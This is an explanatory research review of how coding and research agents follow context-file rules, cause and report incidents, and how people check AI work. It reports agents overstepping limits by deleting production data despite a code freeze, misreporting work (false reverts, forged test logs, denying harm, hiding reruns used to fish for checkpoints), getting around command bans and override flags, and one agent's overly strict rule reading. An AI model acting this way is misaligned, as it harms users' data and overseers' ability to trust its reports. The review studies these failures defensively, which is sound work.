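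The researchers also looked for new violations in 7,480 commits. Commits with visible signs of an agent broke a dependency rule 0.29 per cent of the time, compared with 0.16 per cent for other commits. There were only 14 violations, too few to tell whether agents are worse than people at following such rules. The low rates do suggest that new violations of this kind are rare, whether or not an agent writes the code.

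### How often agents follow what they read

An agent can only follow a rule that is in its context. Harnesses load AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md automatically, but many projects keep their rules for contributors in other files. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents follow those rules. They gave four agents real issues to solve from 49 open-source projects that had rules about AI contributions, using a protocol they had fixed in advance.

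When the harness had not already loaded the rule, the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 unaided runs. In 242 of the 248 runs that broke a rule, the agent never opened the policy. A rule in a file that the harness doesn't load is therefore close to useless with these agents.

Loading a rule makes an agent more likely to follow it but does not guarantee compliance. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested a very simple rule across 1,650 sessions. The context file required Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with a particular comment, supposedly for an internal audit system. None of the 1,669 functions from sessions without the file had the comment. With the file, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main model in the experiment, included it in roughly 60 to 68 per cent of functions.

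McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, moved the rule from top to bottom and split the instructions across several files, but none of these changes had a detectable effect on compliance. Compliance stayed at about 64 per cent even when a second file contradicted the rule. The task had a much larger effect. Compliance ranged from 84.4 per cent when the agent built a new button to 45.1 per cent when it reworked an existing sidebar.

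Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on. The odds of compliance dropped by about 5.6 per cent with each further function, and the first omission typically came at the fourth. McMillan had not predicted this pattern but noticed it during the analysis, and one of the three longer tasks showed no steady decline, so the finding needs replication. It fits Anthropic's warning that models can lose track of instructions in long sessions.

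The comment had no effect on whether the code worked, but the experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that agents might not take a rule about testing any more seriously. In addition to the unaided runs, the researchers tried putting the exact text of a project's rule in AGENTS.md. Separately, when an unaided run broke a rule, they sent the agent one message that named the rule and asked for a fix. The table gives the share of runs that complied with rules requiring the agent to disclose AI assistance and with rules requiring it to run checks before submitting.

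| Agent and model | Disclosure: unaided | Rule in AGENTS.md | After feedback | Verification: unaided | Rule in AGENTS.md | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23% | 20% | 81% | 54% | 46% | 97% |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 17% | 60% | 55% | 4% | 8% | 100% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 40% | 76% | 96% | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 77% | 97% | 42% | 42% | 90% |

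Quoting the rule raised disclosure for three of the four agents but left verification almost unchanged. GPT-5.3-Codex ran a required check in one of 25 unaided runs and two of 26 runs with the rule in AGENTS.md. It did so in every run after feedback, which shows that it had been able to run the checks all along. If this result holds more widely, instructions to verify work are among the least effective that developers write in context files, despite being among the most common.

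These results may not generalise. Most cells in the table contain only 25 to 30 runs. The quoted passages came from policies for contributors, and an agent may respond better to a direct command such as "run npm test before you finish". The feedback came from a checker that had been given the exact rule that applied. A hook that runs the test suite can give equally precise feedback about a failing test, but not about every rule in a policy.

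Rules that require an agent to hold back worked worst. Some of the projects ban AI contributions altogether, but no agent declined to contribute in an unaided run. When AGENTS.md quoted the ban, GPT-5.5 declined in three of 30 runs and the other agents never did. Even after a message pointing out the ban, the best result was seven refusals in 30 runs. Unlike a requirement to run a test, these rules conflict with the user's request, so the agent cannot follow both.

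Cai and colleagues studied 160 rule changes in real projects and measured how well each project's code and other files complied before and after the change. Average compliance rose from 49.14 to 72.13 per cent.

The increase is encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that the rule caused it. Developers may have rewritten the code by hand while they changed the rule, or moved to a better model. They may also have changed rules when compliance was unusually poor, in which case some improvement was likely anyway. Comparing these rules with similar unchanged ones would have helped. Compliance was already near half before the change, which suggests that many new rules describe practices a project partly follows. McMillan's experiment gives stronger evidence of cause, though for a much more artificial rule.

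### Do context files help agents solve the task?

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 438 Python tasks. Of these, 300 came from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of past issues in popular projects. The researchers built the other 138 from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written context files. Each agent attempted the tasks without a context file and with a model-generated one. On the 138 new tasks, it also used the developers' own file.

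Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 per cent on the standard tasks and 2 per cent on the new ones, but both differences could easily be chance. The generated files also raised costs by 20 and 23 per cent respectively. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4 per cent on average, but a difference at least that large would appear about one time in five if the files had no effect. These files also raised costs by up to 19 per cent.

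The instruction files changed what the agents did. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Agents given instruction files also ran more tests, searched more and read more files, which explains the higher costs. Overviews of the codebase, which vendors recommend including, did not help agents find the relevant files sooner.

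This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that agents barely changed their verification when given the rule, because Gloaguen and colleagues measured how often agents ran tests on average, not whether they ran the particular check that a project required. Choosing uv over another package manager also differs from adding a check. The agent was going to install packages anyway and the file only changed how, whereas a rule that adds a step at the end has to overcome the agent's tendency to stop.

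In this experiment, context files raised costs without helping agents solve more tasks. That is good evidence that a context file doesn't make an agent generally more capable, but little evidence about whether a rule prevents one specific mistake. The tests measured whether the agent delivered the behaviour the task described, while a developer who writes "use uv" usually wants consistency, and a line about American dates matters only for tasks that touch the supplier's files. The experiment also used only Python, which models know well, and models that vendors have since replaced.

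A smaller experiment, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), reached a similar result. It compared two agents on three Python projects and detected no gain in correctness, though it could not rule out effects smaller than about 10 to 15 percentage points. One way of selecting which context to load reduced wasted runs of the full test suite. More testing isn't always better, which is also why OpenAI told an earlier Codex model to hold off on tests in interactive use.

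The effect on cost is less clear. Ghimire and Damian cite an experiment by Lulla and colleagues in which AGENTS.md files reduced agents' running time and the amount of text they produced. These files save money when they spare the agent a search but add expense when they prompt more tests and exploration, so the net effect probably depends on the file.

### What enforcement adds

If an agent overlooks a third of its written rules, a developer can have software check for compliance. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) presents a system in which a language model reads the context file, restates each rule precisely and writes a program to check it. Some of these programs intercept commands. For example, the instructions for Microsoft's VS Code editor forbid the command "npm run compile", so the system would place a small program in front of npm that rejects the command and shows the agent the rule.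 Other checks search the code for forbidden patterns or trace which parts of the program import which. If a rule needs judgement, a language model issues a warning instead of blocking the action.

Sharma tested the system with GPT-5.2 on the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks under three conditions. In the first, the agent had only the context file. In the second, an AI critic also reviewed the agent's changes against the file. In the third, ContextCov's checks reviewed the changes instead of the critic. The critic and the checks could each send work back up to five times.

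| Condition | Final changes with no detected violation | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Context file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Context file and AI critic | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Context file and ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The compliance figures make ContextCov look better than it is, because the same checks gave the agent feedback and produced the scores, so the agent could fix flagged violations before it was scored. Human annotators agreed with only about 83 per cent of a sample of the violations that the checks flagged in existing code, and the scores leave out any violations the checks missed. A model had also written the context files from the projects' documentation, because the old projects had none. The result shows that agents usually fix a violation when a program points it out, which is consistent with what Yang and colleagues found about feedback, but it is weaker evidence that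 the code did what developers would have wanted.

The rise in solved tasks is harder to dismiss, because the benchmark's own tests measured it. Agents solved 172 tasks with ContextCov and 159 with the file alone. Extra attempts can't easily explain the gain, because the critic allowed just as many and produced no gain. Runs with ContextCov took longer, averaging 422 seconds instead of 328.

Automatic enforcement also requires somebody to decide what each rule means, a question that advice can leave open. ContextCov applies ambiguous rules strictly, so "use pnpm" blocks every other package manager throughout the project, even if the author meant only one folder. Sharma considers this the safer error, because a developer can add an exception. But the checks flagged 5,435 possible violations in existing code. Ghimire and Damian found that nearly a fifth of dependency rules were already false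 when they were written, so a team that switched on such checks would first have to sort out which rules it wanted to enforce.

### When an agent takes a rule too far

The most recent experiment, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), shows that a strict reading can have drawbacks. Dhuri publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis before running four agents in October 2026: Claude Code with Opus 5.5, Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. The agents built features in up to 20 small web services with no context file, a 278-word file of rules, or a neutral file of the same length. Dhuri judged the results with tests that the agents could not see or edit.

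Three of the agents scored almost the same with the rules as without them. Codex's score fell from 99.0 per cent without the rules to 67.7 per cent with them. It scored 100 per cent with the neutral file, so the content of the rules caused the drop, not the presence of a file.

The trouble came from a rule about idempotency keys, which are codes sent with requests so that the server can recognise a repeat and a customer who clicks twice isn't charged twice. The file required keys for any operation that a client might retry, such as a payment. It also included instructions to implement exactly what the task specified and to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Codex wrote services that required keys for operations where the task had not mentioned them. The hidden tests sent requests without keys, so the services rejected them.

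In 11 of its 36 steps under the rules file, Codex reported that it had finished and every test passed, although its code failed more than half of Dhuri's hidden tests. Codex's own tests did pass, because it had written them to fit its reading of the rules, but the code still didn't do what the task described. A rule to run the tests before finishing would have changed nothing, since Codex already did so in every step.

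The 11 steps came from only four projects, and in each project the later steps inherited the first mistake, so they amount to four decisions. Dhuri also concedes that the file's wording supports Codex's reading and that the hidden tests encode Dhuri's own reading. Naming the operations that need a key could fix this file. But three agents interpreted the same words differently, and a developer cannot easily predict how a new model will interpret them.

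The experiment couldn't show whether the rules prevented bugs, because the agents' code had no real bugs of the kinds that the automatic checkers look for, even without the file. The checkers flagged 31 suspicious places in the code, but Dhuri reviewed them without knowing which condition each came from and judged them all to be false alarms.

Dhuri also tested whether a rules file could keep three of the agents from taking forbidden actions, such as calling a destructive function or sending a password-like token to an address that a planted instruction supplied. Most of these runs had a gate between the agent and the service to block forbidden requests. Agents attempted a forbidden action in five of 90 runs, three without the rules file and two with it. OpenCode with DeepSeek made all the attempts, and the gate stopped them all. In one run with the rules file, the agent tried to call the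 destructive function seven times. In its final message, it acknowledged that AGENTS.md required a second person's confirmation, which it didn't have.

The rules may still have had some influence. Without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project in all five relevant runs. With the file, the token never reached the service, though the gate blocked one attempt. Five runs per condition are too few to be confident that the file made the difference.

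Dhuri had planned to run the agents with and without the rules file while no gate was in place, to see whether the file alone would restrain them. This would have been the most important comparison, but a mistake in the script left the gate on for both conditions. Only the runs with the neutral file had no gate, and in seven of those 45 runs a forbidden request reached the service. This confirms that agents sometimes make such requests, but not what the rules would have changed. Each condition also had only 15 runs per type of boundary, fewer than the 20 Dhuri had set as the minimum for a verdict. Dhuri also did not run the planned tests of outdated rules or of repeating the rules at each step.

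The gate did show that a block works however the agent interprets its instructions, as long as someone can list the forbidden requests in advance. It would not have helped with the idempotency keys, because Codex did nothing forbidden there. Only tests that someone else had written from the task itself exposed that mistake.

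## What did users change after an agent destroyed data or falsely reported success?

After an agent destroyed data, the people and companies involved mostly changed what agents could reach and how they would recover from the next mistake, and relied much less on better instructions. This pattern comes from a few detailed accounts, the best of them written by the person who lost the data. Larger collections of incidents show what kinds of failure people report, but not how often agents cause them.

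### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the SaaStr community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software for users. He had worked with the agent for nine days, and both the app and its database were inside Replit, according to an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission.

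*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent had credentials for the live production database and used the same database for development. During the freeze, it ran commands that deleted the live data. Fortune (2025) put the loss at records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The agent's reports made things worse. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the agent fabricated test results and data, and wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covers database changes. The engineer Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback against the agent's advice and recovered his data.

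In screenshots described by SFist (2025), the agent also told Lemkin that it had "panicked". This explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because the model produced it afterwards. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still write to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said in the post confirming the deletion that the company had begun to separate development and production databases automatically.

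### A revert that never happened

A false report can do damage even when no data is lost. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes a complaint that a Claude Code user filed on GitHub in autumn 2025. The user had told the agent to patch a live service by adding new code without modifying any existing code. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, could edit configuration files and push its changes.

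The agent modified a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the user objected, the agent replied that it had reverted the file and that the diff showed no changes, but the changes were still there. It had also added a package without checking that the package would run on the service's platform, which crashed the production system and forced an emergency rollback.

The user could have caught the false claim by running the diff command themselves. The passages that Al Hasan and Biswas quote mention hours of debugging and lost trust, but no new safeguard. They recommend that tools support every claim of completion with evidence, such as a diff or a record of the commands that ran.

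### How DataTalks.Club lost its database

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, a community that runs free courses on data engineering and machine learning. He described his loss in his newsletter, in alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and later in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

In February 2026 Grigorev asked Claude Code to move a new website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description and records what it manages in a state file. Claude Code advised him to keep the new site separate from the existing course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month.

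He ran the agent in a mode that skips permission checks, and its credentials allowed it to delete the whole platform. He had also moved to a new laptop and left Terraform's state file, its record of existing resources, on the old one. Without that record, Terraform started creating about a hundred resources instead of the five or six he had expected. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the new duplicates, leave production alone and show him the list first.

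While that cleanup ran, Grigorev copied over an archive containing the old state file. The agent unpacked it into the working folder, so Terraform's record now described the live platform. The agent then proposed "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in that record, as "cleaner and simpler" than removing items one at a time. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it run. The command deleted the database, the network and the servers, along with two and a half years of students' homework and projects.

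Unlike Replit's agent, this one disclosed the deletion. It displayed the command beforehand, and when Grigorev asked where the database was, it reported that the database was gone. Grigorev had approved the command, but he hadn't noticed the new state file, so the deletion was much larger than he intended. Deleting the database also deleted his nightly backups. AWS found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it after 24 hours.

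He changed a good deal while he waited:

- Agents would no longer run Terraform commands. He would review each plan and run the commands himself.
- He switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS.
- He made backups that do not depend on the database or on Terraform.
- Every night, an automated job would restore the latest backup to a new database and run a simple query on it.
- He moved the state file to shared storage, so that changing laptops could not leave Terraform with an empty record again.

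In the interview Grigorev also mentioned putting the new project in a separate Terraform setup. He had considered a separate AWS account but decided it was too much work for one person. He listed deletion protection and independent backups among his guardrails but didn't repeat the ban on agents running Terraform. He may simply have left the ban out, but it is also the safeguard that takes him the most time, and he said he did not want to go back to doing everything by hand.

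Neither account mentions a change by Anthropic or AWS. Grigorev blames his own process, which let an agent reach production at all.

### Losses later in 2026

In July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, as Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The agent had unrestricted permissions, and backups saved only part of the data. It reported the loss openly, and the headline quotes it as saying that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame.

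In September a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* notes that the post has since disappeared. SC Media UK's headline, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, gives the cause. A junction is a link that makes a folder stored in one place appear in another, so a program that empties the link can delete the original files. Both cases have far less evidence behind them than Grigorev's, and the September one depends on that single post.

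Other software can also make it easier for an agent to do damage. Prisma, a company that makes database tools, describes an agent that was asked to add one database field and dropped 87 tables because a settings file pointed at production. When Prisma's tool blocks a dangerous command in an unattended run, the error message includes the option that overrides the block, and an agent trying to finish its task may add it. Prisma has removed an older prompt that offered to reset the whole database, but that isn't enough to protect a developer whose settings file points at production.

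### Which safeguard addresses which cause

Poor decisions by the model, permissions wider than the task needed, and a lack of independent backups and separate environments contributed to these losses. Replit's agent broke an explicit instruction, but it could only delete live data because it had production credentials and shared the live database. Grigorev's agent should have checked what the state file contained before proposing to destroy everything in it. An account with narrower permissions would have limited the damage from the same mistake, and an independent backup would have shortened the outage.

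| Safeguard | Who adopted it | Cause it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews and runs infrastructure commands | Grigorev | Poor decisions, wide permissions | The person may misunderstand the command |
| Separate development and production databases | Replit | Wide permissions, missing separation | The agent can still damage development data |
| Deletion protection | Grigorev | Wide permissions | Anyone with enough access can switch it off |
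| Independent backups with a nightly restore test | Grigorev | Missing backups | The site still goes down, and recent data may be lost |
| Separate Terraform setups | Grigorev | Missing separation | Both projects remain in one AWS account |
| No prompt offering a database reset | Prisma | Poor decisions | Override options remain |

Most of these safeguards don't depend on the agent's judgement, so they provide little evidence of whether the model itself improved. None of them would have exposed the false revert, because detecting it requires checking the actual files.

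Excess permissions are also easy to grant by accident. In Dhuri's boundary experiment, a setup mistake left API keys for four AI vendors in every agent's environment. One run printed all four keys, but no run used another vendor's key.

Blocking particular commands is weaker than removing access. Grigorev mentions a post about a Codex agent that could not run a delete command and wrote a Python script that did the same thing. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) cites similar reports of agents getting around a ban on the version-control program git. The three, who work at a German research centre, built an environment that runs the agent in a container, away from the developer's own files and credentials. A container still needs sensible limits on what the developer connects to it. If Grigorev had put the same AWS credentials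 inside one, the agent could still have deleted the database.

### Rebuilding the incidents to test the causes

Someone reporting an incident can name a cause without showing that it mattered, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 incidents offline, in 108 versions. Nearly every version had a control meant to differ only in the hazard blamed in the original report.

In the Replit version, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search during a code freeze. The project's tests use the production database and recreate one of its tables, so an agent that runs them to check its fix wipes 1,206 records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Five models worked on both versions. They wiped the live records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs. Most developers want an agent to run the tests, but here doing so destroyed the data because of the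 project's setup.

Across all the rebuilt incidents, the five models caused harm in 18 to 33 per cent of runs with the hazard and at most 1 per cent without it. Differences between the incidents explained 75 per cent of the variation in harm, and differences between the models only 2 per cent. This is good evidence that the environment matters a great deal, but weaker evidence that better models won't help, because vendors have since surpassed the five tested, which included GPT-5.6 models and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12 per cent of runs on the 63 rebuilt incidents it completed, compared with 15 to 35 per cent for the original five on the same incidents.

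Wang and colleagues also tried several remedies on the incidents that each model had repeated most often, where harm occurred in 85 to 98 per cent of runs:

- Repeating the rule in the user's message left harm at 67 to 80 per cent.
- Providing a safe way to do the task without mentioning it left harm at 67 to 100 per cent. Naming that safe way in the task cut it to between 17 and 60 per cent.
- A warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence cut harm to one run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to at most 62 per cent for the other models.

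The warning worked best for Sonnet, but somebody has to know about the hazard to write it, and Grigorev didn't know that his state file had changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went ahead after identifying the danger in 22 of its 49 harmful runs, and in those runs even a warning just before the step did not help.

Asking for confirmation prevented all harm in 135 runs. However, the confirmations came from a simulated user who approved only actions that the task had asked for. Anthropic's experiment with professional testers showed that real people are much less reliable. Checks such as lists of allowed actions and spending caps failed to prevent harm in 26 of 730 runs. When the researchers adapted the scenarios to get around such checks, harm occurred in 98 of 352 runs, which is another reason to remove access rather than filter commands.

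The rebuilt Terraform incident was less informative. The actual Codex and Claude Code products each avoided the deletion in all three runs. But three runs can't rule out a fairly common failure, and a short rebuild may miss what made Grigorev's session go wrong, including the earlier cleanup and the archive that arrived halfway through.

In the same experiments, GPT-5.6-luna omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 18 of 49 harmful runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 77 of 136. The final message is therefore an unreliable way to find out whether an agent caused harm.

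### What the collections count

Al Hasan and Biswas assembled the largest set of failures specific to coding tools. They collected 16,586 issues from the GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools, used three language models to narrow these to 789 candidates, and then read those themselves. They confirmed 547 failures that had occurred during ordinary work and gave each one every label that applied.

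| What the agent did | Reports | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke or ignored an explicit instruction | 221 | 40% |
| Irreversibly deleted code, data or system files without authorisation | 134 | 24% |
| Got around an access restriction | 100 | 18% |
| Claimed an action it had not taken | 86 | 16% |
| Forged evidence, such as a test log | 53 | 10% |
| Presented flawed or unverified work as sound | 50 | 9% |

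The last three rows come closest to false completion reports. They add up to 189 labels, but one incident can have several labels, so these rows cover between 16 and 35 per cent of the incidents. The first row comes closest to changes beyond the request, but it also includes cases where the agent failed to do something the user had asked for.

Wang and colleagues searched the web for incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 and found 253, covering many kinds of agent. Of the 72 that caused real harm and met their other criteria, 62 involved no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm (32 cases). The leading causes were acting on the wrong target, such as the live database (23 cases), and taking a high-impact step without a confirmation or limit (21 cases). Only seven cases were mainly about disobeying an instruction.

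Seven out of 72 is a much smaller share than the 40 per cent on GitHub. Wang and colleagues gave each incident a single root cause, so some incidents involving disobedience could have been counted under another cause. People may also be especially likely to file a complaint when an agent ignores them, while news outlets may be especially likely to report a deleted database.

### Why the counts are not failure rates

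No collection of incidents records how many sessions ended without trouble, so the reports can't show how common these failures are. A hundred deletions would be alarming in 10,000 sessions but barely noticeable in 100 million. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own 487 records, which include 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which did real harm. For 390 of the records, the sources don't describe how existing safeguards performed, and people seldom report a safeguard that worked, such as deletion protection that stopped an agent. Incident reports therefore make safeguards look worse than they are, and they cannot show whether Grigorev's new ones have prevented a second loss.

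Even sensible reporting can get the cause wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* blamed an agent for wiping a finished season, but Wang and colleagues note that the broadcaster's investigation attributed the loss to human error. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their own 253 records after checking better sources. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, wrongly described Cursor as an Anthropic product, an error that matters when working out which vendor should change what.

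Quiet failures are probably the most undercounted. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a 35-megabyte dataset. The agent chose a database costing $375 a month, and the developer found out six months later from a bill of about $2,400. Near misses are occasionally reported on GitHub. In one, an agent relying on an eight-day-old document planned to overwrite a working production system, and afterwards wrote that it would have done so "confidently".

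## How do researchers check the sources, analyses and proofs an AI gives them?

Researchers look up the citations an AI gives them, rerun its analyses and compare its summaries with the literature. In mathematics, they can also have a program verify every step of a proof. This is the most reliable of these checks, although a person still has to confirm that the proof is of the intended statement. The other checks depend on careful reading, and authors and reviewers have missed fabricated references in thousands of papers.

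There is less evidence about checking in research than in coding, and it comes mainly from audits of papers, tests of research agents and a few first-hand accounts. These sources are more useful for finding errors that got through than for estimating how many people check. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used AI at work. People reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves. These are self-reports, and some of the pattern may come from easy tasks, where people have good reason to trust the AI and little to think about. But the pattern resembles what Huang and colleagues saw when they watched developers, who read code closely in their own field and otherwise mostly tried out the program.

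### Does the cited work exist?

If an assistant writes that a drug halves the risk of stroke and cites a paper, the user has to check that the paper exists and reports that result. Even then, the paper may be the wrong source, for example if a larger trial later found no benefit. The user can confirm with a search that the paper exists, but needs knowledge of the field to judge whether it is the right one to cite.

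Whether a cited work exists is also the easiest thing to check automatically, so most measurements concern it. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Their software extracted about 742,000 references, picked out those that seemed to cite work from these conferences or from a large preprint archive, and searched databases for their titles. It found no close match for 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. The researchers then looked for these works by hand and confirmed that 295 papers cited at least one that didn't exist.

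Of those papers, 20 were from 2024 and 275 were from 2025. At the latest conference, 3.7 per cent of papers had a fabricated reference. The true numbers are probably higher, because the software ignored many references to work published elsewhere.

The manual step mattered because nine out of ten papers that the software flagged had no confirmed fabrication. Only 5 per cent of papers with one flagged reference contained a fabricated reference, compared with 61 per cent of papers with four. Isolated flags often came from errors in reading the PDF.

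*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows how badly an audit can go wrong without that step. In January İlter reported that 17 per cent of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no existing work. After a reader questioned the figures, İlter repeated the audit using the papers' source files instead of their PDFs. This time İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14 per cent. The original program had garbled valid identifiers and then failed to find them. None of the 939 citations it had flagged matched a fabricated reference. It had also failed to read any citations from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabricated references.

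Audits of other fields have also found fabricated references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers computing education, where most suspicious references likewise turned out to be ordinary mistakes. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes Topaz and colleagues' *Lancet* study of biomedical papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) covers four large collections of papers from several fields.

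| Audit | Papers examined | Fabricated references |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 from three language technology conferences | At least one in 295 papers |
| İlter | 50 surveys of research on language models | 13, in four papers |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | Computing education literature | 30, in 14 papers |
| Topaz and colleagues | About 2.5 million biomedical papers | 4,046, in 2,810 papers |
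| Yin | About 2.5 million papers in four collections | An estimated 146,932 in 2025 alone |

The last two figures differ so much partly because the studies used different methods. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a standard identifier, which left out more than a fifth of the total. Yin estimated how far the share of titles missing from the databases had risen above its level before language models. This method can detect fabricated references that have no identifier, but it could also count other changes in what people cite. Yin considers the estimate conservative.

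The rise in fabricated references is clearer than their total number. Topaz and colleagues found that one in 2,828 papers contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Even at the latest rate, any single paper is unlikely to contain one, but a reader who uses hundreds of papers will probably come across one.

### Why authors and reviewers miss them

Peer reviewers seem to look up few references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 fabricated citations in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. It also reports that GPTZero, a detection software company, found more than 50 in submissions to another leading AI conference, ICLR 2026. Reviewers had given some of those submissions an average score of 8 out of 10. The scores may have been fair to the rest of each paper, but they don't show that anyone had checked the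 bibliography.

In court, opposing lawyers have a reason to check each other's citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, the airline's lawyers could not find several decisions that their opponents had cited. ChatGPT had invented them, and the judge fined the two lawyers responsible and their firm $5,000. Clients can also have a reason to check. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* notes that the consultancy Deloitte Australia had to refund A$98,000 after fabricated citations were found in a report it had written for the government.

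A quick lookup can miss a fabricated reference. Nine of İlter's 13 fabrications were what he calls chimeric references, which combine details of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One of them cites Self-Refine, a real paper about models that improve their own answers, and gives the correct identifier. But it lists invented authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title. A user who clicks the link will reach a real paper on the right subject and may see no reason to look further.

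Comparing the authors' names with those on the page would expose this reference. But software that did this flagged only two of the nine, and İlter found the other seven by reading the entries with Claude's help. A wrong author list suggests that whoever wrote the entry didn't have the paper open, though the claim may still be right.

Sakai and colleagues warn against assuming that every fabricated reference came straight from a chatbot. An author can also copy one from Google Scholar or a reference manager that has picked up someone else's error. In both cases the remedy is to find the paper itself, because a database entry is weaker evidence.

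All these audits count cited works that don't exist. A real paper that contradicts the sentence citing it would pass all of them, so a low fabrication rate is weak evidence that an assistant's citations support its claims.

### Checking a literature summary

A literature summary may contain hundreds of claims, too many for most users to check individually. They can check a random sample instead, but if one claim in 20 is wrong, a user who checks 20 claims will find no error about 36 per cent of the time.

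References are even harder to sample, because fabrications are rare and clustered. The worst paper in İlter's audit had seven fabricated references out of 336. A reader who picked ten at random would have had a 19 per cent chance of including a fabricated one, and picking 50 would have raised the chance to only 68 per cent. Two papers contained 11 of the 13 fabrications, so finding one bad reference is a good reason to check the whole list.

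Sampling cannot reveal work that the summary left out, so the user also has to search independently. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which their research group, Epoch AI, asked agents to invent a new technique for training language models and compared the results with a recent paper by human researchers. The agents' reports barely mentioned existing work, even where the agents' reasoning showed that they had built on it. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the human paper in training, searched the project's code for the name of that paper's method, then based its solution on the method without mentioning it.

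A reader who checked every citation in that report would still have thought the idea was new. Someone who knew the field or searched for similar methods would have been much more likely to notice that it wasn't.

### Checking a data analysis

An analysis gives the user more to check, because the agent usually leaves code and data behind. The user can rerun the code to see whether it produces the reported numbers, look at the data between steps, and work out one figure by hand, each of which catches different errors.

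*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an error that rerunning the code would not have caught. GPT-6 Astra was running a small experiment on other models and set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. Astra reported this as an important finding about the models' abilities, although its own setup had caused it.

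Running the same code again would give much the same result, but anyone who opened the raw output would see the blank answers. Someone calculating the score by hand would also have to decide how to count them. Suppose a model answered 78 of 100 questions, got 60 right and left the other 22 blank. Its score is 77 per cent if the blanks don't count and 60 per cent if they do.

By contrast, fresh runs would have helped in the test that Owen and Bye describe. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. When they failed to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even when the method does nothing.

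Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention reruns at all. Owen and Bye are unsure whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion, but either way the researchers had to check each result themselves. Sol's best method achieved 15 per cent of the human paper's improvement after they excluded the inflated part of its gain and allowed for slower training. Vendors have since replaced both models, and the newer ones may behave differently.

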